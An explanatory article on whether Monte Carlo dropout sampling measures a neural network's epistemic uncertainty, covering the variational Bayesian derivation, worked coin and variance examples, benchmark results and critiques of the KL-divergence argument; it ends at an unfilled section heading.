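# Does dropout sampling measure what a neural network does not know?

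## What dropout sampling is and what it is meant to measure

Dropout sampling, also known as Monte Carlo dropout, estimates how uncertain a neural network's answer is. It runs one trained network many times on the same input, with a different random selection of units switched off each time. The spread of the outputs is meant to measure what the network has not learned. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) presented the method as approximate Bayesian inference, which takes less computation than the full calculation that probability theory prescribes for learning from data. Critics argue that the spread depends largely on a number the user picks, and that it need not fall as the network is trained on more data. Others care little about the derivation and judge the method only by whether its score is useful in tests.

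The question matters because a neural network returns an answer for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one, and people tend to read the largest probability as the network's confidence. Gal and Ghahramani sketch a two-class problem where this reading fails. The fitted curve keeps rising beyond the last training example, so the softmax puts a point far from all the data in class 1 with probability 1. Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026), who sort galaxies by shape, describe the same problem in practice, where classifiers often assign merging galaxies, image artefacts and other objects outside the training classes to a known class with high confidence. If a separate number flagged such cases, a system could pass them to a person. Gal and Ghahramani give the examples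 of a post office sorting letters by zip code and a nuclear power plant.

### Dropout as a training technique

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting, the tendency of large networks to fit chance details of their training examples and then do badly on new ones. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, proposed switching off randomly chosen units, along with their connections, during training. A unit is one of the simple functions that make up a network's layers. It cannot come to depend on particular other units, because any of them may be switched off at any step. Each random selection leaves a smaller, "thinned" network. A layer of *n* units has 2ⁿ possible selections, so training samples from a huge number of networks that share one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

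The dropout rate, *p*, is the probability that dropout turns off a given unit. (Gal and Ghahramani use the same letter for the probability that the unit stays on.) *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the usual range. After training, practitioners normally turn dropout off and rescale the weights to make up for the extra active units. The network then always gives the same output for the same input.

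### The sampling procedure

Dropout sampling leaves dropout on after training. For each input, the user:

1. draws a random mask, a string of ones and zeros that keeps some units and switches off the rest;
2. runs the network with that mask and records the output;
3. repeats this *T* times with fresh masks and the same trained weights;
4. takes the mean of the *T* outputs as the prediction and their variance as the uncertainty.

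If the passes give outputs *y*₁, …, *y*_T with mean *ȳ*, the dropout variance is Σ(*y*ₜ − *ȳ*)² / (*T* − 1). Gal and Ghahramani add a constant to it for noise in the observations, but the dropout variance as defined here excludes that constant.

In a small example, the last layer has four units that contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the output, so the network returns 10 with dropout off. At a rate of 0.5, dropout removes each unit with probability one half and doubles the contributions of those that remain, which keeps the average output at 10. A pass that removes only the second unit returns 2 × (1 + 3 + 4) = 16. If four more passes return 6, 12, 6 and 10, the five outputs have a mean of 10 and a sample variance of 18.

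The variance over all sixteen possible masks, though, is 30. The estimate from five passes was off by 40%, which is not unusual. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-Level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, give a formula for the sampling error of the estimated variance. For roughly bell-shaped outputs, the typical relative error is √(2/(*T* − 1)), which is 71% for five passes, 20% for fifty and 14% for a hundred. Current work uses all three numbers of passes: five for the driving policies in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), fifty for the car-crash models in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), and a hundred for the benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods. Each pass requires a full run of the network, although the passes can run in parallel.

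More passes reduce only this sampling error. They bring the estimate closer to the variance implied by the weights and the dropout rate, but that variance may be unrelated to what the network does not know.

Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the intended use on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks on the earlier part of the record and used them to predict values well beyond it. With dropout off, a five-layer network predicted an absurd value at a distant point, with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout sampling, the same network's prediction was still absurd but had a wide uncertainty band. The method is meant to flag a bad prediction, not correct it.

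### Prior, posterior and prediction

The claim that dropout sampling is Bayesian uses three terms that can be explained with an example. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin without knowing its kind. Before any toss, each kind has probability 0.5. This is the prior, the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the data.

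The first toss comes up heads. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of heads under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to sum to one. The 90% coin gives heads nine times as often as the other, so the updated probabilities, called the posterior, are 0.9 and 0.1. To forecast the next toss, we average the predictions of both kinds of coin, weighted by the posterior. This average is called the predictive distribution, and it gives heads a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A second head raises the posterior probability of the 90% coin to 0.988 and the forecast to 0.89.

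In a neural network the hypotheses are settings of the weights. Each setting *w* gives its own prediction for an input *x*, and the predictive distribution averages those predictions over the posterior given the data *D*:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

With millions of weights, nobody can compute this integral exactly. The standard approximation is to draw a limited set of weight settings from the posterior, or from something close to it, and average their predictions. Dropout sampling outwardly does the same. Each mask, applied to the trained weights, gives one setting, and the average over *T* passes replaces the integral. Gal and Ghahramani argue that these masked settings are draws from an approximation to the posterior of a particular model.

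### Two kinds of uncertainty

We don't know which kind of coin the unknown coin is or how its next toss will land, and more tosses will reveal only its kind. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro's example of aleatoric uncertainty is measuring a table repeatedly with a ruler, where the readings keep varying no matter how many are taken. The lecture notes illustrate epistemic uncertainty with a classifier trained on one picture of a cat and a hundred of dogs. It fails on many cats, and more cat pictures would help.

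Dropout variance is supposed to capture only the epistemic part of the uncertainty. For numerical predictions, the two parts can be separated easily if the network outputs both a mean and a noise variance on each pass. The average of the noise variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means estimates the epistemic part.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. For example, Valdenegro-Toro classifies the error from a badly chosen model as epistemic, while Atila and Spence (2026), who train on noise-free simulations in *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems*,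 classify it as aleatoric. So "epistemic uncertainty" may refer to different quantities in different studies.

### Entropy and mutual information

Classifiers need a different measure of uncertainty because their outputs are probabilities. The usual choice is entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and greatest when all classes are equally likely. For two classes, the maximum is 0.693 nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms.

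Predictive entropy is the entropy of the mean prediction across passes, and it stands for the total uncertainty. It cannot distinguish a noisy input from an unfamiliar one. Mutual information can, at least in principle. It is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean of the entropies of the single predictions, and it measures how much one would learn about the answer by finding out which weight setting is right. Two passes are enough to show the difference:

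| Probability of class 1 in the two passes | Mean prediction | Predictive entropy | Mean entropy of the passes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Every row has the same mean prediction and the same total predictive entropy, so neither quantity can distinguish between the rows. When the passes give 0.9 and 0.1, each prediction is fairly confident but the two conflict, which suggests missing knowledge. When both passes give 0.5, the predictions match, and all of the uncertainty counts as noise.

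As the theory predicts, the mutual information between the kind of coin and the next result falls from 0.368 nats before the first toss to 0.146 after one head and 0.021 after two. The entropy of a single toss, once the kind of coin is known, stays at 0.325 nats.

The row with 0.6 and 0.4 shows a possible weakness of mutual information, which is almost zero even though the passes favour opposite classes. Gillis and Trappenberg report the criticism that mutual information understates epistemic uncertainty when the predictions are vague but distinct. The low value is correct as a measure of information, because learning which pass was right would barely make the forecast more certain, but it is a poor warning that the choice of class is unstable.

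### What to expect of a measure of ignorance

Valdenegro-Toro lists several properties that a number meant to measure ignorance should have, however it is derived. Most of the dispute over dropout sampling is about three of them.

The number should generally fall as relevant data accumulate. A thousand more pictures of dogs would do little to lower it for pictures of cats. Even with relevant data, it can still rise after a single observation, as when a tail following a head puts the two coins back at even odds.

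A measure of what a network does not know should be higher where training data are missing, both outside the range of the data and in gaps within it. A score that falls as data are added could still fail this test if it falls everywhere, including in regions where no data were added.

The size of the epistemic uncertainty should also be trustworthy. A reasonable test is whether the whole forecast is calibrated, meaning that stated uncertainty matches observed error once noise is included. Of the answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. Valdenegro-Toro asks that epistemic confidence be readable as the probability that the prediction is correct. Taken literally, that is too strict, because someone who knows a coin is fair has no epistemic uncertainty about it and will still call about half the tosses wrong. Calibration alone is not enough, however. A classifier that is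 right 80% of the time and attaches 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to doubt.

The epistemic part is harder to test by itself because, as Valdenegro-Toro notes, model uncertainty has no true value to compare it with. Researchers can check whether the score rises and falls as it should, or whether it predicts errors. They can also compare it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that takes too much computation for routine use but gives the closest available reference for the exact posterior.

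Even the exact posterior depends on the model and the prior. Suppose the coin from the bag is fair, a possibility the prior left out, and a hundred tosses give 55 heads and 45 tails. Each of the ten surplus heads multiplies the odds on the 90% coin by nine, bringing them to 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to one. The exact posterior then has almost no epistemic uncertainty and gives heads a probability of 0.9, although the true probability is 0.5. This kind of error is a real risk for neural networks, since Gillis and Trappenberg describe the choice of prior over weights as under-examined. So even if dropout sampling matches some posterior, its score may not be safe to rely on, and a mismatch would not by itself show that the score is useless.

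### Rivals and current use

The comparisons repeatedly include two other methods. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starts, and the disagreement between them is used as the measure of uncertainty. A Laplace approximation is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the trained weights. The curvature of the loss, the error that training minimises, determines the distribution's width.

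Gillis and Trappenberg describe dropout sampling as a widely used baseline, though it is older than deep ensembles and, they say, generally weaker when the data shift. People use it largely because it is convenient. The driving policies that run five passes, for example, use it because it needs no additional networks. They use the score only during training, to shape rewards.

There is less evidence that dropout sampling helps in these applications than its popularity suggests. Atila and Spence used it in networks that predict how a simulated 37-storey steel frame sways in an earthquake, and found that predicted variance rose and fell with actual error. Their networks also learn a noise level of their own, so we can't tell from the correlation how much dropout sampling contributed. In the galaxy study, Prakash and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It was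 0.0095 for a standard classifier, 0.0026 for one with a distance-based loss, and 0.0033 when they added dropout sampling to the second. The improvement came from the new loss, and dropout sampling slightly reduced it.

The method also requires a network with dropout, which many of the largest networks no longer have. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a trend towards training large language models without dropout, and reports experiments in which models trained on a single pass through their text did better without it.

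## The case that dropout sampling approximates a Bayesian posterior

Gal and Ghahramani argue that training a network with dropout is already approximate Bayesian inference. They reason that, under certain approximations, the ordinary dropout loss matches the loss that a standard Bayesian method would minimise for the same network. This match would justify treating the spread of predictions across dropout masks as epistemic uncertainty. Gal's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), makes the strongest version of the claim, that a network already trained with dropout is a Bayesian neural network and has all the properties of one.

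### Variational inference

The standard method is variational inference. It replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. The usual measure of closeness between a candidate q(w) and another distribution p(w) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(w) log [q(w) / p(w)] dw

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as q puts probability where p has little.

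We can't compute the divergence from the posterior directly, because the posterior is unknown. But for any q, the following holds exactly:

log p(D) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The left side does not depend on q, so maximising E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior) minimises the divergence from the posterior. Variational inference uses this expression, called the evidence lower bound, as its objective. The expected log-likelihood is higher when q favours weights that explain the data, and the KL term lowers the bound when q moves away from the prior.

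In the two-coin example from the previous section, the posterior after one head is 0.9 and 0.1, and log p(D) is log 0.5, or −0.693. A q that stays at even odds scores −1.204. This is 0.511 below log p(D), and that gap is the KL divergence of q from the posterior. A q equal to the posterior scores −0.693, the maximum.

If the family allows only certainty, q must put all its probability on one coin. Choosing the 90% coin scores −0.799, a shortfall of only 0.105. This unjustified certainty scores better than even odds. Gal acknowledges the bias as a known limitation of variational inference, whose objective penalises q heavily for covering places where the posterior has no probability but only lightly for missing places where it has some. The resulting uncertainty tends to be too small.

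### Dropout as a distribution over weights

To use variational inference, one has to choose a family of distributions. Gal and Ghahramani choose one that reproduces dropout. For each layer, take a matrix M of ordinary weights and a random vector z of zeros and ones, in which each entry is 1 with probability 1 − p. Then set

W = M · diag(z)

Multiplying M by diag(z) sets a column of M to zero wherever z has a zero. Each column holds the weights that multiply one unit's output, so zeroing the column has exactly the same effect as switching off the unit. In symbols, (M · diag(z))h = M(z ∘ h), where h is the vector of unit outputs and ∘ multiplies entry by entry.

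In the earlier example with four units and a dropout rate of 0.5, q gives each of the sixteen masked versions of the last layer a probability of 1/16. A real network has far more versions, but the only weights to learn are those in M, so training changes all the versions together.

### From the variational objective to the dropout loss

Three further steps turn the variational objective into the loss that people already use.

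1. **One mask per example.** The expected log-likelihood is a sum over the *N* training examples, and each term is an average over all masks. The derivation replaces each average with its value under a single random mask. The estimate is noisy but unbiased, and drawing a fresh mask for each example is what dropout training does anyway.

2. **Squared error as a likelihood.** Suppose the observed answer is the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/τ, where τ is the precision. Then −log p(y | x, w) equals (τ/2)‖y − ŷ‖² plus a constant, so maximising the likelihood means minimising squared error. In classification the usual softmax loss is already a negative log-likelihood, and τ is 1.

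3. **The KL term as weight decay.** The prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/l². The number l is the length-scale, and a larger l favours smaller weights and smoother functions. The KL divergence from this prior is then approximately (1 − p)(l²/2)‖M‖² plus a constant, where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A penalty on squared weights is known as weight decay, and practitioners often add one to discourage large weights.

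Changing the sign and dividing by τN gives

(1/2N) Σ ‖yₙ − ŷₙ‖² + λ‖M‖², where λ = (1 − p)l² / (2τN)

with one penalty per layer and a similar one for the biases, the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums. This is the ordinary dropout loss with weight decay, so the weights that minimise it also maximise the approximated variational objective.

The KL step is the least secure. The distribution q consists of isolated points, while the prior is continuous, so Gal and Ghahramani replace each point with a very narrow Gaussian of width σ. Each column of weights is then drawn from one of two Gaussians, one centered on zero and the other on the learned values. With many units, the two barely overlap, so the divergence reduces to a simple sum. One term, −log σ², does not depend on M and drops out of training, but it grows without limit as σ goes to zero, and critics object that the divergence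 is then undefined. Gal and Ghahramani reply that computers have finite precision, and that even at a σ of 10⁻³³, log σ is −76, which is still a finite constant.

Gal's thesis offers an alternative in which the prior covers only a finite set of weight values, with probabilities proportional to exp(−l²‖w‖²/2). The KL term then matches weight decay exactly.

### Predictive variance and the noise constant

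For numerical predictions, the constant that Gal and Ghahramani add for noise is 1/τ, so the total variance is

Var(y) ≈ 1/τ + dropout variance

Practitioners usually choose the weight decay λ by trial and error, and the formula for λ then gives the precision:

τ = (1 − p)l² / (2Nλ)

This only works if the user also chooses a length-scale. For the Mauna Loa data, Gal and Ghahramani report a weight decay of 10⁻⁶ and a precision of 10⁵, which means a noise standard deviation of about 0.003 on the normalised data. With 200 examples and a dropout rate of 0.1, these figures imply a length-scale of about 7. If the length-scale were 1, the same trained weights would give a noise standard deviation of 0.021, nearly seven times as high. Gal suggests setting the length-scale from the density of the inputs and how wiggly the function is expected to be, or tuning it on held-out data.

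For a fixed noise level and length-scale, the formula also makes the weight decay fall in proportion to 1/N, so the prior counts for less as data accumulate, as a Bayesian would want.

### The claim about deep Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its covariance function specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together, which determines how smooth the functions are and how uncertainty grows away from the data. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one such process into the next.

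Gal and Ghahramani start from a Gaussian process whose covariance function averages f(w·x + b) f(w·x′ + b) over random w and b, where f is the non-linear activation function that each unit applies. They approximate this average using *K* random samples of w and b, which turns the Gaussian process into a network with *K* hidden units and Gaussian priors on its weights. A similar construction for each further layer gives a deep network.

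Their claim covers networks of any depth and with any activation function, provided that dropout precedes each layer of weights. They write that such a network is "mathematically equivalent to an approximation" of a deep Gaussian process, after averaging over the parameters of the covariance function. This is weaker than saying that dropout computes the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. The derivation approximates the process with a finite network, and approximates that network's posterior with the distribution of the randomly masked weights. For layers after the first, it also needs a covariance function chosen to match the dropout network, and it approximates the integral in that function with a single random term.

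The condition about every weight layer matters too, since many networks use dropout only near the end. Gal and Ghahramani treat such a network as Bayesian in the layers with dropout and as having a single best guess for the weights in the other layers. In applied work, *A Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network-based Generalized Linear Model* (2022) restates the equivalence for networks with many units per layer and a small σ, and uses it to estimate uncertainty with no more computation than an ordinary network needs.

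The Bayesian argument does not require Gaussian processes. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, derive it directly for networks with a prior on their weights. Their derivation covers convolutional networks, the standard design for images, even if they do not correspond to any Gaussian process.

The Gaussian-process view does, however, explain why dropout's uncertainty estimates may be poorly calibrated. A Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on the chosen covariance function, so it need not be calibrated, and Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge that the same holds for dropout. They suggest comparing an input's uncertainty with that of other inputs. A standard deviation of 5 is high if most inputs have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but low if most have standard deviations between 10 and 15. This comparison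 ranks inputs by uncertainty but does not estimate how large the error is likely to be.

### Exact steps, approximations and the dropout rate

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Treating a switched-off unit as a deleted column of weights | Exact |
| Maximising the variational objective instead of minimising the divergence from the posterior | Exact, if the divergence is defined |
| Using one random mask per example | Unbiased estimate |
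| Restricting q to masked copies of one set of weights | Approximation of unknown size |
| Replacing the KL term with weight decay | Approximation for a Gaussian prior and many units; exact for a suitable discrete prior |
| Replacing a deep Gaussian process with a finite network | Approximation; unnecessary if the model is a Bayesian neural network from the start |
| Averaging over *T* passes at prediction time | Sampling approximation that improves with *T* |

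The restriction on q is probably the most serious of these. Even if the other steps were exact, the best available q could still be far from the posterior, just as it was wrong to be certain about the coin even after choosing the best one.

The dropout rate is part of q. Training finds the best M for a fixed rate but doesn't choose the rate. One of the constants that the derivation discards depends on p, so adjusting p to lower the ordinary dropout loss would not be variational inference. The theory still requires optimising the rate, and a user who keeps the default of 0.5 has skipped that step. Gal says that good calibration depends on it, and that one way to do it is to try several values and keep the one that gives held-out data the highest probability. The thesis also describes a way to learn the rate.

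Gal points out that even at a fixed dropout rate, the prediction can have any amount of variance, depending on what the rest of the network does with the randomness in the weights. For example, two last layers could both output 10 with dropout off, one from a single unit that contributes all 10 and the other from a hundred units that contribute 0.1 each. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the variance is 100 in the first case and 1 in the second. Since the units' contributions depend on the input and on the learned weights, the variance can differ between inputs and respond to data. Experiments are needed to test whether training makes it respond in the right way.

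### Extrapolation and interpolation

In the Mauna Loa experiment, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units, at dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2. They compared the activation functions ReLU and tanh. ReLU returns zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, so it can grow without limit, while tanh levels off at −1 and 1. They drew the curves using 1,000 passes, though ten gave a reasonable estimate.

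None of the networks continued the yearly cycle in the carbon dioxide record. Far from the data, the ReLU network's uncertainty kept growing, while the tanh network's stayed bounded. The tanh network's uncertainty was so small that the authors plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible. They explain the difference by the covariance functions that the two activations imply. On this reading, the activation function is part of the prior, so the width of the band far from the data reflects a design choice that most users make for other reasons. A user who switched from ReLU to tanh to speed up training could lose the growing uncertainty far from the data without noticing.

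The authors also compared the two dropout rates in the tanh network. The lower rate gave less uncertainty early in training, but the results were almost indistinguishable by the end. They took this as a sign that the mean and variance were converging to those of the underlying Gaussian process. Gal's thesis repeats the observation but leaves out that explanation. If the observation held generally, it would answer the objection that the user's choice of rate determines the spread of the predictions, but the evidence comes from two similar rates and one small data set.

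A second test used about 200 reconstructed values of the sun's output, with sections removed from the middle of the record. The ReLU network filled the gaps well and its uncertainty rose there, as it should, but Gal and Ghahramani describe it as overconfident. A Gaussian process gave intervals that were too wide. Gal says the result shows the dangers of uncertainty from variational methods, but he also writes in his thesis that the problem seems to matter little in practice.

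The paper's classification test ran twelve rotations of a handwritten 1 through an image classifier, 100 times each, with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7, so the last seven labels were wrong. On the two images labelled 5, the softmax outputs varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. That wide spread on wrong labels illustrates the intended behaviour, but the test involves a single digit.

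### Regression benchmarks

The main quantitative test used ten standard regression data sets, with 308 to 515,345 examples each. Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with two Bayesian methods: a variational method by Alex Graves (2011) and probabilistic backpropagation, by Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015). The networks had one hidden layer of 50 units. Because the networks were so small, Gal and Ghahramani used dropout rates of only 0.05 and 0.005. They tuned τ on held-out data and averaged most results over 20 random splits into training and test data.

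They report the root-mean-square error of the predictions and the log-likelihood, the average log of the probability density that the forecast gave to the true answer. Higher log-likelihoods are better. The measure penalises forecasts that are too vague as well as those that are confidently wrong. Five of the ten data sets show the pattern:

| Data set (examples) | Error: Graves | Error: prob. backprop. | Error: dropout | Log-lik.: Graves | Log-lik.: prob. backprop. | Log-lik.: dropout |
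|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht resistance (308) | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |
| Boston house prices (506) | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Concrete strength (1,030) | 7.19 | 5.67 | 5.23 | −3.39 | −3.16 | −3.04 |
| Protein structure (45,730) | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Song release year (515,345) | 9.034 | 8.879 | 8.849 | −3.622 | −3.603 | −3.588 |

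Dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten data sets, and another method had a clearly lower error only on the yacht data. Training for ten times as long, or adding a second hidden layer, improved the results further. But some margins are small. On the Boston data, the two lowest errors differ by 0.04, with standard errors of almost 0.2.

These results are weaker evidence about dropout variance than they look, because the log-likelihood scores the whole forecast, including the mean and the tuned noise constant. In the paper's own check on the Boston data, the same network with a dropout rate of zero, and so no dropout variance, scored −2.59, almost level with probabilistic backpropagation. Dropout raised the score by 0.13, which means about 14% more probability density on a typical true answer, and part of that gain may come from better mean predictions.

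Gal also reports a follow-up by Thang Bui and colleagues (2016), who repeated the set-up with more methods. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference method, did best on average but took much longer. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that needs less computation, did better than dropout on five data sets and worse on the other five. So on small networks dropout was competitive with other approximations, and a better approximation to the posterior gave better forecasts.

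### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, and has to balance exploring against using what it already knows. Gal and Ghahramani simulated an agent with nine eyes and five possible actions that moved around a two-dimensional maze, collecting red circles and avoiding green ones. A network with two hidden layers of 50 units estimated the value of each action.

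The standard agent usually took the action that looked best and sometimes a random one. The dropout agent used Thompson sampling, which draws one model from the posterior and takes the best action according to that model. To do this, it ran the network once with a random mask, at a dropout rate of 0.1, before each action. After an initial period of random moves, the dropout agent reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches of training, while the standard agent needed 175.

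The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because, according to the paper, it was still making random moves. An agent that sampled from an exact posterior would explore less as evidence accumulated, so the continued random moves are a reason to doubt that the masks tracked what the agent still did not know.

Gal's thesis describes a broader comparison on Atari games by Bradly Stadie and colleagues (2015). After 100 rounds of training, dropout with Thompson sampling outscored the standard approach on seven games and trailed it on six. Boltzmann exploration, which picks actions at random but favors those that look better, and gradually reduces the randomness, beat the dropout agent on eight games and lost on four. It doesn't use a posterior. Gal suggests that the dropout agent was still exploring at that point. The early gain in the maze is real, but another kind of well-timed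 randomness might also have produced it.

### What attracts people to the view

Dropout sampling is practical because it works on networks already trained with dropout, without changes to the network or its training. It adds no parameters, whereas a variational method that gives every weight its own Gaussian doubles the number, because each weight needs a mean and a width. Gal and Ghahramani point to a 2015 method of this kind, by Charles Blundell and colleagues, that predicted no better than dropout despite the extra parameters.

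The theory also suggests improvements that trial and error had missed. Designers of convolutional networks usually didn't use dropout in the convolutional layers because it worsened results. If dropout is approximate inference, it belongs in every layer, and predictions should average over many masks instead of using one pass with rescaled weights. Gal and Ghahramani tried this on two image benchmarks. With dropout in every layer, the usual single pass did badly, but averaging 50 masked passes through the same trained network gave the lowest error of any version they tested.

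Averaging helped existing networks less. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images, Gal reports that averaging 100 passes lowered the error of three published networks from 10.43% to 10.27%, from 9.37% to 9.32% and from 7.95% to 7.71%. Averaging brought no improvement on the much larger ImageNet benchmark. These experiments support using the average over masks, but they do not test the variance across masks.

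Gal tested the uncertainty more directly with active learning, which uses a network's predictions to choose the examples that people should label next. He started with 20 labelled handwritten digits and added ten per round, picking the images with the highest predictive entropy. The networks needed 35 rounds to reach 5% error when the entropy came from dropout sampling, 53 when it came from a single ordinary pass, and 90 when the images were chosen at random. Averaging over masks therefore improved the ranking of images. But because predictive entropy mixes both kinds of uncertainty, the result does not show that the spread measured only what the network did not know.

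## The case that dropout sampling is not Bayesian inference

Several researchers deny that dropout sampling draws from an approximate posterior. Some of their objections concern the mathematics of the derivation, and fixing it would not change any prediction. Others imply that the spread of the outputs is wrong.

### An undefined divergence

The derivation treats dropout training as minimising a KL divergence. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, show that this divergence does not exist for dropout. Ghahramani also co-wrote the paper that made the original claim, and the later paper also proposes a way to repair the theory.

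KL(q ‖ p) is defined only if q is absolutely continuous with respect to p, meaning that q gives probability zero to every set of outcomes to which p gives probability zero. Hron and colleagues illustrate a failure of this condition with a line in a plane. Suppose the positions of darts on a wall follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. A line on the wall has no area, so the probability that a dart lands exactly on it is zero. A second distribution, whose darts all land on the line, gives it probability one. The KL divergence averages the log of the ratio between two densities, but this ratio is undefined because the second distribution has no density over the plane.

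Dropout puts all its probability on isolated points instead of the line. Each mask gives one setting of the weights, and a Gaussian prior gives any finite set of settings probability zero. The posterior does too, because it only reweights the prior by how well each setting explains the data. Some authors by convention call the divergence infinite instead of undefined.

Gal and Ghahramani avoided the problem by replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian. An example with one weight and a standard Gaussian prior shows why this works for training. For a point at 1, the divergence is 2.3 nats when the Gaussian has a width of 0.1, 4.6 at 0.01, and 6.9 at 0.001. For a point at 2, the values are 3.8, 6.1 and 8.4. Both grow without limit as the width shrinks, but the gap between them stays at 1.5, which is enough for training to choose between the two values of the weight.

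### The quasi-KL divergence

Hron and colleagues make this reasoning rigorous. They subtract the growing term, which is the same for every candidate, and let the width go to zero. What remains is the quasi-KL divergence:

QKL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log (q(w) / p(w))]

Here q(w) is the probability of a point, and p(w) is the density of the continuous distribution at that point. In the example, −log p(w) is 1.42 for the point at 1 and 2.92 for the point at 2. Gal's alternative is a prior over a finite grid of weight values. As the grid becomes finer, this prior leads to the same limit.

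The repair, the quasi-KL limit, also avoids some doubtful assumptions. *KL condition*, the appendix of Gal's thesis that derives weight decay, assumes that layers are very wide and that the differences between the centres of the narrow Gaussians are normally distributed. Hron and colleagues object that training determines those centres, so we cannot assume how they are distributed. The argument also needs the weight vectors to grow longer as layers get wider, but standard initialisation keeps their length roughly constant. The quasi-KL limit has the same gradients with respect to the weights as the loss Gal and Ghahramani used, so it leads to the same trained network and dropout variance.

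The usual variational objective can never exceed log p(D), the log marginal likelihood, because an ordinary KL divergence is never negative. The quasi-KL divergence can be negative, however, so the repaired objective is no longer a lower bound on log p(D). Its upper limit is instead the log of a sum, over the points that dropout can reach, of the prior density times the likelihood.

This matters for choosing the prior. The marginal likelihood is the usual Bayesian guide to settings such as the length-scale, and variational methods often use the bound in its place. With dropout, this can favour a network that ignores the data. As the length-scale grows, the Gaussian prior concentrates around zero and its density there rises without limit. If all the learned weights are zero, the repaired objective rises without limit too. *Deep Insights*, the theoretical chapter of Gal's thesis, describes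 a similar failure with narrow Gaussians, where maximising the bound favours a very large length-scale. Hron and colleagues suggest that the missing bound may explain why users have to tune prior settings on held-out data.

The best reply is Gal's discrete prior, which gives every grid point positive probability, so the divergence is finite and the bound holds. But the bound is loose. For example, a grid spacing of one millionth by itself adds about 13.8 nats per weight to the divergence. Gradient-based training also needs continuous weights, so Gal relaxes the discrete problem into a continuous one. Hron and colleagues object that the thesis does not give the details of this relaxation, and that defining it as whatever yields weight decay risks a circular argument.

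Gal tested whether the bound could guide the choice of dropout rate, using networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. With the noise precision τ fixed at 20 or 50, the rates with higher bounds also gave better log-likelihoods on test data. With τ at 10, a rate of 0.5 had a higher bound than no dropout but a worse test log-likelihood. The bound and the test results agreed again when Gal used a thousand times as much data. Gal suggests as one possible explanation that the dropout rate is part of the model rather than the approximation. Each rate would then give a bound on a different quantity.

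Hron and colleagues leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a sensible approximation to the posterior. Their worked example approximates a Gaussian cloud with a Gaussian confined to fewer dimensions. The best solution is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. For example, a cloud with standard deviations of 3 and 1 along its two axes becomes a line with a standard deviation of 3, and all the uncertainty in the other direction disappears. The width of the approximation along the line can still be adjusted in this example. Dropout at a fixed rate is more constrained, because setting the weights also fixes all the points in its distribution and their probabilities.

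### A regression with 1,024 possible answers

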